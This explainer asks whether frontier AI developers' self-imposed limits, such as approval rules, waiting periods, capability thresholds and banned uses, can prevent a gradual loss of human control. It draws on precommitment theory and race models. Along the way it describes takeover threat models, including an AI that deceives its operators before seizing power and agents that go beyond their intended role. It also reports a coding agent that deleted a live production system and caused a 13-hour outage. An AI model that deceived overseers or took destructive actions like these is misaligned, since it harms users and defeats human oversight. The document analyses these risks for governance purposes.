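# Can AI developers' own limits on autonomy prevent a gradual loss of human control?

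## What is a gradual loss of control, and what limits can developers set themselves?

A gradual loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) happens when many small steps, rather than a sudden takeover, erode people's ability to steer, correct or stop AI systems and the institutions that rely on them. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models, have responded to the risks of their own products partly with self-imposed limits, which they adopt without legal compulsion and can change on their own. These limits may cover which actions an AI system needs a person's approval to take, how far AI may help build its successors, or when training and release have to wait. Whether such limits could prevent a gradual loss of control depends on how the loss would happen.

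### Sudden and gradual loss

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with a sudden loss of control. An AI system with aims of its own deceives the people who run it, waits for an opportunity, and then acts to gain an advantage that nobody can undo. In this scenario, people lose control at a specific moment and to a specific system.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if AI improves only incrementally and no AI system ever tries to gain power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same route as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves somebody time or money.

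The distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control matters for detection. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that escapes its surroundings and gathers resources from one that an institution has legitimately installed and that then goes beyond what anyone intended. They judge that today's AI systems already have the abilities the second kind needs, and they would fund detection of it first. Gradual loss of control can also make a sudden loss easier, since an institution that has stopped checking its AI systems is an easier target for one that does seek power.

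### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But they put more weight on the fact that economies and states cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has taken around 60% for over a century. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who might one day refuse an order. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Every economy and state so far has depended on people, so it is easy to overlook how much that dependence matters.

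AI could remove this dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and freed people to do more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. If AI systems can do the complex tasks too, wages would shrink and people would have less to spend. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would replace police and soldiers who could have refused orders.

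This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because each replacement makes sense to the person who decides on it. A company that requires a human signature for every purchase is slower than a rival that has dropped the rule. A ministry saves money by automating its casework, and governments that hesitate have to compete with others that go ahead. A student who expects AI to take over a profession trains for a different one, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes the AI more necessary.

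The combined effect of these choices is hard to reverse because the economy, the state and culture depend on one another. Suppose a government tries to repair the economic damage by taxing AI profits and paying every citizen an income. Citizens who used to fund the state would then live off it, which would give the state new power over them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend the proceeds on lobbying and swaying public opinion. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that infrastructure and markets could become so entangled with AI in their daily operations that nobody could remove it without risking collapse.

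A gradual loss of control might look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a phase they call "relative disempowerment", with strong economic growth, efficient public services and less crime. Elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but AI systems increasingly recommend, draft and apply them. In the worse version, people struggle to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

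The argument that humans could gradually lose control is a chain of plausible steps that nobody has observed in full. Its best empirical support comes from rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive to the public, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) bases its case for taxing AI early on the same comparison. Norway is an exception, because it is rich in oil and firmly democratic, but it had a parliament long before it had oil. That may be a reason to think that institutions built beforehand can survive the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled at a level where it still needed people around it, much of the existing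 dependence on people would remain.

### The objection from owners and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, disputes that people would lose control because they lost their wages. People may stop earning, but some of them will still own the capital. If AI systems do all the work, the income goes to their human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Governments can tax the proceeds, and officials keep the formal powers of their offices. On this view, the result is a severe concentration of power among a few people, which the notes accept as a real danger. For *all* people to lose out, something else would have to go wrong, most likely misalignment, in which AI systems pursue something other than what the people they work for want. The notes doubt that the few dozen people at the head of the leading states and companies would lose power by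 competing with each other if they had truthful AI advisers.

A version of the objection applies to everyone else. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and it treats political action as the proper remedy.

Kulveit replied beneath the notes that someone can hold legal title without having real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the monarch, who once had considerable say in how it was raised and spent, now has almost none. Property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so owners with no other source of income depend even more on the state. He also expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution itself, with the minister or chief executive who heads it reduced to approving what the systems produce. A co-author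 added that leaders might knowingly choose this, accepting a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards.

Another commenter fairly objected to the royal example, because the way English kings lost power looks more like a takeover than a series of sensible delegations. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind. The notes' author also asked why officials do not change an AI system's instructions if they can see that it is bypassing them to serve the institution. The thread does not fully answer this question.

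So the dispute is about whether people with formal power keep real power once they no longer do the work or follow how it is done. The objection seems to defeat the claim that every human being must lose control, but it does much less to reassure the public. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is always some particular party's control. A government can gain it at its citizens' expense, and several parties can also lose it at once. If the people who run AI companies are the most likely to gain control, a self-imposed limit depends on those same people holding back.

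### Autonomy as a scale

The small steps in a gradual loss of control are mostly increases in autonomy, meaning how much an AI system decides and does without a person's approval. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are programs built around a model that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each level is named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

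For example, a programmer might use an agent to help fix an online shop's checkout that charges some customers twice. As an operator, she looks for the fault and decides what to try. The agent suggests a line of code and changes nothing until she accepts it. As a collaborator, she draws up a plan with the agent and they divide the work. The agent writes a test that reproduces the double charge while she reads the payment code, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.

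The agent takes the lead when the user becomes a consultant. It plans and carries out the repair, and asks her questions such as whether customers who have already paid twice should get an automatic refund. She can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but she may be unable to take over and do the work herself. When the user is an approver, the agent stops only at points that somebody has marked in advance as risky, such as putting the new code into the live shop. When she is an observer, the agent finds the fault, repairs it, releases the repair and reports later, while she can only monitor it.

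An agent operating near the upper end of this scale has already caused an outage. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment, the live system that customers use, as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. If a rule had required approval before any deletion, the agent would have had to ask a person first.

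Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple jobs. This matters for self-imposed limits because developers could otherwise restrain autonomy only by building weaker models. Some evidence from use supports the claim. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that existing models could act with more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

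The same findings show that the choice is only partly the developer's. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it proceed without case-by-case approval more often than newcomers do. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, describe a wider pattern in which people review agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to hand over. This judgement rests on interviews and literature, not measurement, but it fits the bug-fixing case well. The programmer could slide from approver to observer by clicking "yes" without reading, even if nobody changed a setting.

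Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a different scale in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. It has three levels: a system achieves objectives that others set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They argue that no AI should work at the top level without responsible human oversight. The agent that repairs the shop and reports later is below that level, because someone else decided that the shop should work. Yet a gradual loss of control requires only enough agents of this type, so a ban on AI that forms its own goals would do almost nothing to stop the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

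### Four kinds of self-imposed limit

Developers can restrain themselves at several points, and each kind of limit bears on a different part of the mechanism.

Approval rules require an agent to get a person's consent before certain actions. Claude Code's approval prompts are an example, unless the user has approved the actions in advance. These rules address the route to loss of control in which people inside an organisation hand over decisions one at a time. They keep a person involved in decisions and informed enough to object. They can fail without any obvious sign if that person starts approving requests without reading them.

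Developers can also act earlier, by restricting AI's part in AI research. One example is a waiting period, 14 days in a version raised in 2026, during which a developer does not use a newly trained model to make later models more capable. Such restrictions address recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists automated research that outruns its safeguards as a separate cause of lost control. Speed also worsens all the other problems Kulveit and colleagues describe, because regulators and voters have less time to respond to each change. A restriction of this kind could give them some more time, but it would do nothing about the models already in use.

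A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that calls for new safeguards or a halt. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. Feng and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's framework, which classed systems showing "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk. A developer can apply a threshold to further training, use by its own staff or public release. If a threshold applies only at release, the company can use the model to write its own code for months before the new safeguards are due.

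Thresholds could prevent the loss of control that comes through the supply of models, because a model can't replace anyone if nobody can use it. They are weaker against gradual loss because they measure whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to make a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a jump in ability. A model might stay below every threshold in a safety framework and still be good enough to take over a ministry's casework.

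Banned uses are applications that a developer prohibits however capable the model is. For example, a developer could forbid customers to run weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Adewumi and colleagues discuss a similar standard called "meaningful human control", which includes the power to suspend an attack. Bans on uses in the armed forces, policing and the courts would protect areas where a state still depends on the cooperation of its own people. They would not cover the ordinary office work from which most people earn their living. None of the four kinds of limit does much about falling wages, unless a developer bans uses that make up a large part of its market.

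### Voluntary, unilateral and conditional limits

Self-imposed limits are voluntary, meaning that no law compels the developer to adopt them. A limit stops being self-imposed if a legislature later writes it into law. A developer keeps a unilateral limit whatever its rivals do, but keeps a conditional limit only as long as its rivals keep a comparable one.

Suppose a developer requires human approval before its agents delete anything, and a competitor sells an agent that deletes without approval. Under a unilateral limit the developer keeps the rule and accepts the lost sales, while under a conditional limit it may drop the rule but needs a way to find out what the competitor is doing. Anthropic has taken the conditional view of a pause. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single laboratory would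 only change who leads, and proposed a verifiable arrangement among several laboratories in several countries.

### What "prevent" would have to mean

We can't say whether limits prevent a gradual loss of control until we define "prevent". There are three reasonable definitions, and a limit can meet one but not another. All three require the limit to have changed what the developer did. If people supervise an agent because it is too unreliable to run unattended, a rule against running it unattended deserves no credit for that supervision.

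Preventing a gradual loss of control could mean stopping it, so that people's share of important decisions no longer falls while the limit is in force. Kulveit and colleagues suggest quantities to track, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision. This is a demanding standard, and they expect restraints on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restraint gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They had in mind laws, taxes and social norms, and a rule that a company can withdraw on its own seems weaker than these.

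If "prevent" means "slow", a limit can succeed as a stopgap. Judging whether it did requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes directly. The closest substitutes are to compare a developer before and after it adopts a limit, or to compare a developer that has the limit with one that doesn't. Both are imperfect because developers tend to adopt limits when their models are changing anyway. How much a delay helps also depends on what people do with it. Six extra months help if a legislature passes a law in that time or if researchers find a better way to check an agent's work.

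Finally, "prevent" could mean keeping the process reversible. People might hand over a great many tasks and still be in control, provided they could take the tasks back without more disruption than they were willing to accept. This meaning fits the worry most closely, because Kulveit and colleagues are alarmed by a loss that nobody can undo. It can also be tested directly. The online shop could switch its agent off for a fortnight and see whether its programmers can still find and repair a fault in the payment code. For that to work, the shop has to keep paying people who know the code, even though it hardly ever uses their knowledge.

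## How could self-restraint keep people in control?

The case for self-restraint rests on the idea that if people lose control of AI, they will lose it through decisions that somebody could have made differently. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People lose control through choices, so different choices can keep it.
2. A few frontier developers make many of the choices that matter most.
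3. A developer that fixes a rule in advance will hold back on occasions when it would give in if it judged each case as it came.
4. When one developer works carefully, its rivals come under pressure to do the same.

If all four are true, a company that restrains itself could protect people who have never bought anything from it.

### Control as a matter of choice

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can change the chance that building AI leads to disaster. He thinks that whether they lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he expects the risks to become very small, though never zero.

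Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in December 2026 that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He does agree that developers can make the risks worse by blundering, and he thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. That exception matters here because a gradual loss of control happens largely through economic and social change.

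OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warned in a statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People can't correct a plan they don't understand. Suppose a finance minister's AI adviser faithfully serves her aims but produces a tax reform that nobody in the ministry understands. She can accept or refuse the plan, but she can't improve it, because she can't tell a good amendment from a bad one. If such plans usually turn out well, she will find it harder every year to justify refusing them.

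OpenAI proposes limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, or as people themselves become more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He expects alignment and people's ability to monitor what a model is doing to become constraints first. He leaves society to decide how far above human intelligence is too far.

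This supports the premise that control depends on choices, but careful training and testing are not enough if a well-made system can still be too far ahead of people. In that case, a developer has to decline at some point to build something it could build. A ceiling on the smartest system, like a capability threshold, would not limit the more ordinary AI that could take over a ministry's casework.

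### Whose choices matter

Developers act before their customers do, so the online shop from the earlier example can't hand its payment code to an agent that nobody has released. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. That helps explain why few companies can build such models.

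However, there is still more than one developer, and withholding a model achieves little if another company sells an equivalent. Carlsmith describes two options for a single cautious company. It can "burn a lead", which means using its lead over rivals to do safety work. A company that is three months ahead can do this for three months before it starts to fall behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps while publishing safety research that anyone can use. The companies that stay in the race then continue to pose the risks it wanted to avoid.

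Once a model is on sale, its customers make many of the decisions that add up to a gradual loss of control. A developer can influence those decisions through default settings and banned uses, but it doesn't decide whether a ministry replaces its clerks with the model. Developers therefore have fairly strong control over the supply of new capabilities, but much less over what institutions do with them.

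### Why fix a rule in advance?

Precommitment is the idea that people can do better by restricting their own later choices. Its literature is mostly about smoking, drinking and getting out of bed. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling defined the problem narrowly, as one that arises when a person's preferences about an act differ at the moment of action from what they were beforehand, and she would settle the matter early if she could. An ordinary change of appetite doesn't count. A hotel guest has this problem if she knows she will watch the late film but wishes now that she wouldn't, so she asks for a room without a television.

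Jon Elster's book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its name from the most famous case of self-restraint. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. According to Schelling, Elster suggested that the two sides of a divided person are usually unequal, with one planning ahead and arranging constraints while the other thinks only of the present episode.

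Managers at an AI company can be in Ulysses' position. When they write a safety rule before they are under pressure, they know they will later be pushed to release a finished model because a rival has set a launch date and investors expect revenue. But Elster's inequality is less reliable in a company than in a person, because managers who want to drop the rule can also plan, for example by commissioning a report that argues for an exception.

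In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Schelling recommended rules so clear that no clever reasoning could make them ambiguous. Such rules defeat what he called "salami tactics", in which someone takes a little at a time, never enough to seem worth a fight. He thought a limit of zero cigarettes was easier to enforce than a ration, just as it may be easier to ban nuclear weapons from the battlefield altogether than to specify when armies may use them. He had tried a ration himself, allowing tobacco only after the evening meal. It worked well, but it led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westbound flights across the Atlantic, when it stayed afternoon throughout. He also ate token sandwiches when he left the ski slopes so that he could smoke on the drive home.

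The psychologist George Ainslie explained why a clear line can work even when nobody else enforces it. His law-review article *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* describes the will as a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves. One cigarette does almost no harm, but a smoker who has resolved to quit learns from it what she is likely to do tomorrow. If she treats each choice as a precedent, the whole plan depends on each one, and a clear line stops her from pretending that today was an exception. But the same reasoning may lead her to conclude after one clear breach that the plan has failed, and to give it up entirely.

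A gradual loss of control happens in small steps, which are easier to notice when a rule is precise. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every deletion of customer data. If an agent deletes a file without approval, everyone can see that the company has broken its rule. If the rule requires only "appropriate oversight of risky actions", managers can remove the approval step from one type of action after another without breaking the rule on any particular day.

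Anthropic's waiting period combines a bright line, fourteen days, with terms that require judgment. The terms that Olle Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* cover only models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Somebody at Anthropic has to decide which models and projects qualify. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably could be safety research or product development, depending on who describes it. This leaves room for the company to follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

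### Why a promise to oneself binds less

A clear rule is still weak if its author can rewrite it. In his 1982 lectures, Schelling noted that nobody can make a legally binding promise to himself, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. American law likewise let people back out after they had asked others to hold them to a resolution. A man could check in to a "fat farm" to lose weight, but he couldn't authorise the management to keep him there once he asked to leave. He could, however, enlist in the army for the discipline and be held to it, because the army had its own interest in the contract.

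No one else enforces a developer's self-imposed limits unless the developer arranges it. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself when its commitments end. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by then.

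People can bind themselves without a court. In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (1984), Schelling listed a dozen or so ways, such as letting somebody else hold the car keys, submitting to surveillance, and paying $100 to a political candidate one despises for every cigarette smoked without giving a day's notice. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, are a form of surveillance. They can't stop a company from changing its rule, but they make it harder for the company to break the rule secretly.

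A developer could also promise not to weaken a safety rule until 90 days after announcing the change. Schelling described people who followed a similar rule for smoking. They could smoke whenever they liked, provided they waited three hours after deciding to. They rarely gave notice, and when they did, they nearly always withdrew it before the time was up. Anthropic's waiting period is different because it delays the use of a model, not changes to the rule.

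Notice periods work against impulses that pass, such as a smoker's craving, which may fade in three hours. But a rival's lead doesn't fade in 90 days and may well grow, so a company tempted by competition will probably want to change the rule just as much when the notice period ends as when it began. The delay would still help if outsiders used it to object.

### If-then commitments

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a form of precommitment for AI called "if-then commitments". A developer declares that *if* a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, *then* certain safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay development or release if they aren't ready. For example, a company might commit that if a model can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it won't release the model until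 users have no easy way of getting that help from it.

Developers can commit in advance to limits that apply only if a model gains a particular capability, as they do with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. This lets a company decide before the model exists and before anyone has spent heavily on training it. People who disagree about the danger can also accept the same commitment, because those who expect the capability never to appear also expect the limits never to apply.

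The weak part of an if-then commitment is usually the condition. Capabilities come in degrees, and the developer often chooses the test and interprets the result. Suppose the condition is that a model can do a week of an engineer's work without help, and a new model succeeds on four of ten test tasks. Someone under pressure to release it can say that it can't do the work reliably. If the company had written down beforehand that three successes would count, there would be much less to argue about, although the ten tasks might be the wrong ones.

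Carlsmith prefers this kind of structured restraint to a single long pause. He would apply it again at each new level of capability and give developers a realistic way to meet the standard and move on. But he also wants decisions to depend on context, and accepts that the right standards might change if projects outside the restraints were catching up. This conflicts with the logic of the bright line, because a company tempted to cross it would make the same argument about its rivals.

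Carlsmith's worry is still reasonable. Schelling himself saw no guarantee that binding promises do more good than harm, because people might commit to contracts they later regret. A rule about AI written three years ago could easily be aimed at the wrong danger. One solution would be to leave the rule's content open to revision but fix who may revise it, how much notice they must give, and whose agreement they need.

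### The race to the top

One company's restraint could spread to the rest of the industry through what Amodei calls the race to the top, the idea that one developer's careful practice pushes its rivals to match it. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and said Anthropic aimed to make AI companies compete on safety.

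In the second essay, Amodei explains how this is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He gives the most detail about recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

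The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the evidence for it is the recollection of a chief executive whose strategy depends on it, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. This could push rivals in a good direction for a while, but they would have little reason to keep up an expensive practice once they discovered the mistake.

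Recruitment also seems likely to spread some practices better than others. A rival can match a published risk report by paying staff to write one, but matching a six-week delay to a new model means releasing its own model six weeks later, and customers may leave in the meantime. Mowshowitz calls the promise to give embedded evaluators employee-like access an excellent commitment "from Anthropic, and then from OpenAI", so a rival did follow in that case. He adds that both companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

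Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but that its record vindicates the approach. He adds that it has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to keep to its mission. In a footnote, he says that a company can also race to the top from behind, though less powerfully.

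Mowshowitz uses that footnote to argue against him, saying that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He also considers the practice at the "top" badly inadequate. If he is right, rivals could match Anthropic's practice perfectly and still be unsafe, and they would reach superintelligence sooner. He thinks the extra influence from being first doesn't justify the extra speed, since a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

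Häggström makes a similar complaint, noting that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach the dangerous level once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison assumes that the danger is a single precipice, which fits a sudden loss of control better than a gradual one. Even so, the race to the top can only spread the standard that the leading company has set.

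### Buying time and using it

Restraint gives researchers the time they need at each stage of development to make sure the next stage will be safe. The amount of time matters even if AI systems do most of that research. But restraint by itself doesn't make an AI system any safer. Carlsmith treats it as one of several things that have to work together, along with progress in safety techniques and the ability to evaluate risk. He therefore disagrees with campaigners who want the AI safety community to give up on technical work and push almost entirely for restraint.

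Carlsmith also offers a rough way to judge whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose safe superintelligence would end ordinary causes of death, which kill about 0.75% of people a year, and other threats to human survival, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. Each year of delay then means another year of those risks. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. He is describing an ideal case in which everyone slows down together and restarts at the right moment, and he doesn't claim that a single company's pause would do as well.

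The calculation depends on the risk falling while people wait. Alignment research might reduce the risk that an AI system pursues the wrong aims, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to take it. To guard against that, legislatures also need to use the extra time to write rules, ministries need to keep staff who can do the casework, and voters need to find out what has changed.

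### What the argument needs to be true

How much of the argument has to hold depends on whether "prevent" means slowing a gradual loss of control or keeping it reversible. To slow the loss for a while, a developer needs a lead over its rivals and a rule that it keeps for as long as the lead lasts, but it doesn't need others to copy the rule. To keep the loss reversible, customers would also have to retain the skills and staff to take work back, which a developer can encourage but can't require of everyone.

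To stop the loss of control altogether, the limits would have to cover everyday uses of AI as well as spectacular ones, and the companies that observed them would have to supply nearly all the AI that institutions could buy. Someone other than the developer would also need the power to enforce its rules. Rivals would have to copy a strict enough standard, and copy it faster than the leading company's own progress sped everyone up.

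According to Diario TI, Amodei says that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Until it is, each developer has to accept the disadvantages of restraint without knowing whether the others are restraining themselves too. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 had come at "a real competitive cost" and that the company could not tell whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

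## Why might competition undo restraint?

A developer that holds back while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and investors without making anyone safer. This is the usual case against self-restraint, but it combines three arguments, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right. Developers may cut precautions to finish before their rivals. Customers may prefer AI systems that act without waiting for approval. And firms that hand more decisions to AI may outgrow firms that hand over fewer, even if nobody at either kind of firm changes their mind about how much to hand over.

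### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the first argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

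A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution helps a team very little. If μ is 0.1, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping a few precautions.

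The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. With *n* teams at the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also makes disaster more likely whenever it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

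*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. They choose *s* = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. With five such teams *s* falls to 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

The most surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely when the two teams know more about their capabilities. If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster rises from zero to one in three. If both capabilities are public, it rises to five in twelve, or about 42%.

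A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is close. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. The other team can win by setting its own safety just below 0.3, and if it considers defeat as bad as disaster, it prefers a roughly 30% chance of success to certain defeat. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.5. The other team could then catch up only by abandoning every precaution, which would gain it nothing, so the leader wins with a 50% chance of disaster.

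Risk can be lower when teams' capabilities are public than when they are private. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the formulas give a 67% risk when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.

The information in the model is about who is ahead, so this is not an argument against embedded evaluators and published risk reports. The model includes no promises and therefore no way to check whether they are kept. An evaluator could confirm that a developer observed its waiting period without telling rivals how good the new AI model is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers who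 publish test scores with each new AI model have moved towards the case of public information.

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of any real danger. One assumption is that the winner takes everything, whereas AI companies sell to the same customers for years, and a company in second place can still earn a lot. Another is that safety always slows development. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. For example, the agent that deleted a live system at Amazon Web Services was both dangerous and a poor product.

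The disaster in the model is also a single event at the end of the race, like the canyon in Häggström's comparison. But the way teams might get there also applies to a gradual loss of control. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team could reduce its precautions a little, then a little more as the others respond. Developers could drop approval rules in the same way, one type of action at a time.

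### Systems that act and systems that advise

Developers would feel some pressure to sell more autonomous systems even if they weren't racing to build anything. Holden Karnofsky, who described if-then commitments, had earlier suggested building powerful AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it, while an agent would find the route and then drive. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose to agents, for one reason related to economics and another related to intelligence.

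The economic reason is that human oversight is slow. As one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up more of the total time, so speeding up that part further helps less. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed.

As AI improves, an approval rule slows work down by a larger factor. Suppose the online shop's agent takes ten minutes to repair a fault and a programmer takes ten minutes to check the repair. Dropping the check makes the work twice as fast. If a later agent needs only one minute for the repair, dropping the check makes the work eleven times as fast. The shop then has far more reason to get rid of the rule, even though the rule hasn't changed.

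People may also stop improving on what AI systems can do alone. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. A ministry's casework has no undisputed winner as chess does, so the ministry may be unable to tell whether its clerks improve decisions. That uncertainty could lead it to keep them for years or to drop them.

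Gwern thinks the argument from intelligence matters more. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run its own experiments and look things up, while a pure tool has only what people give it. He offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool and sometimes do better. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. In practice, it might have to learn some of this by making mistakes on a system people are using. The proof also considers only how well the task is done, and a buyer might reasonably accept slower work that they can follow.

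Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that developers are making their systems more like agents because it is good business and users want it.

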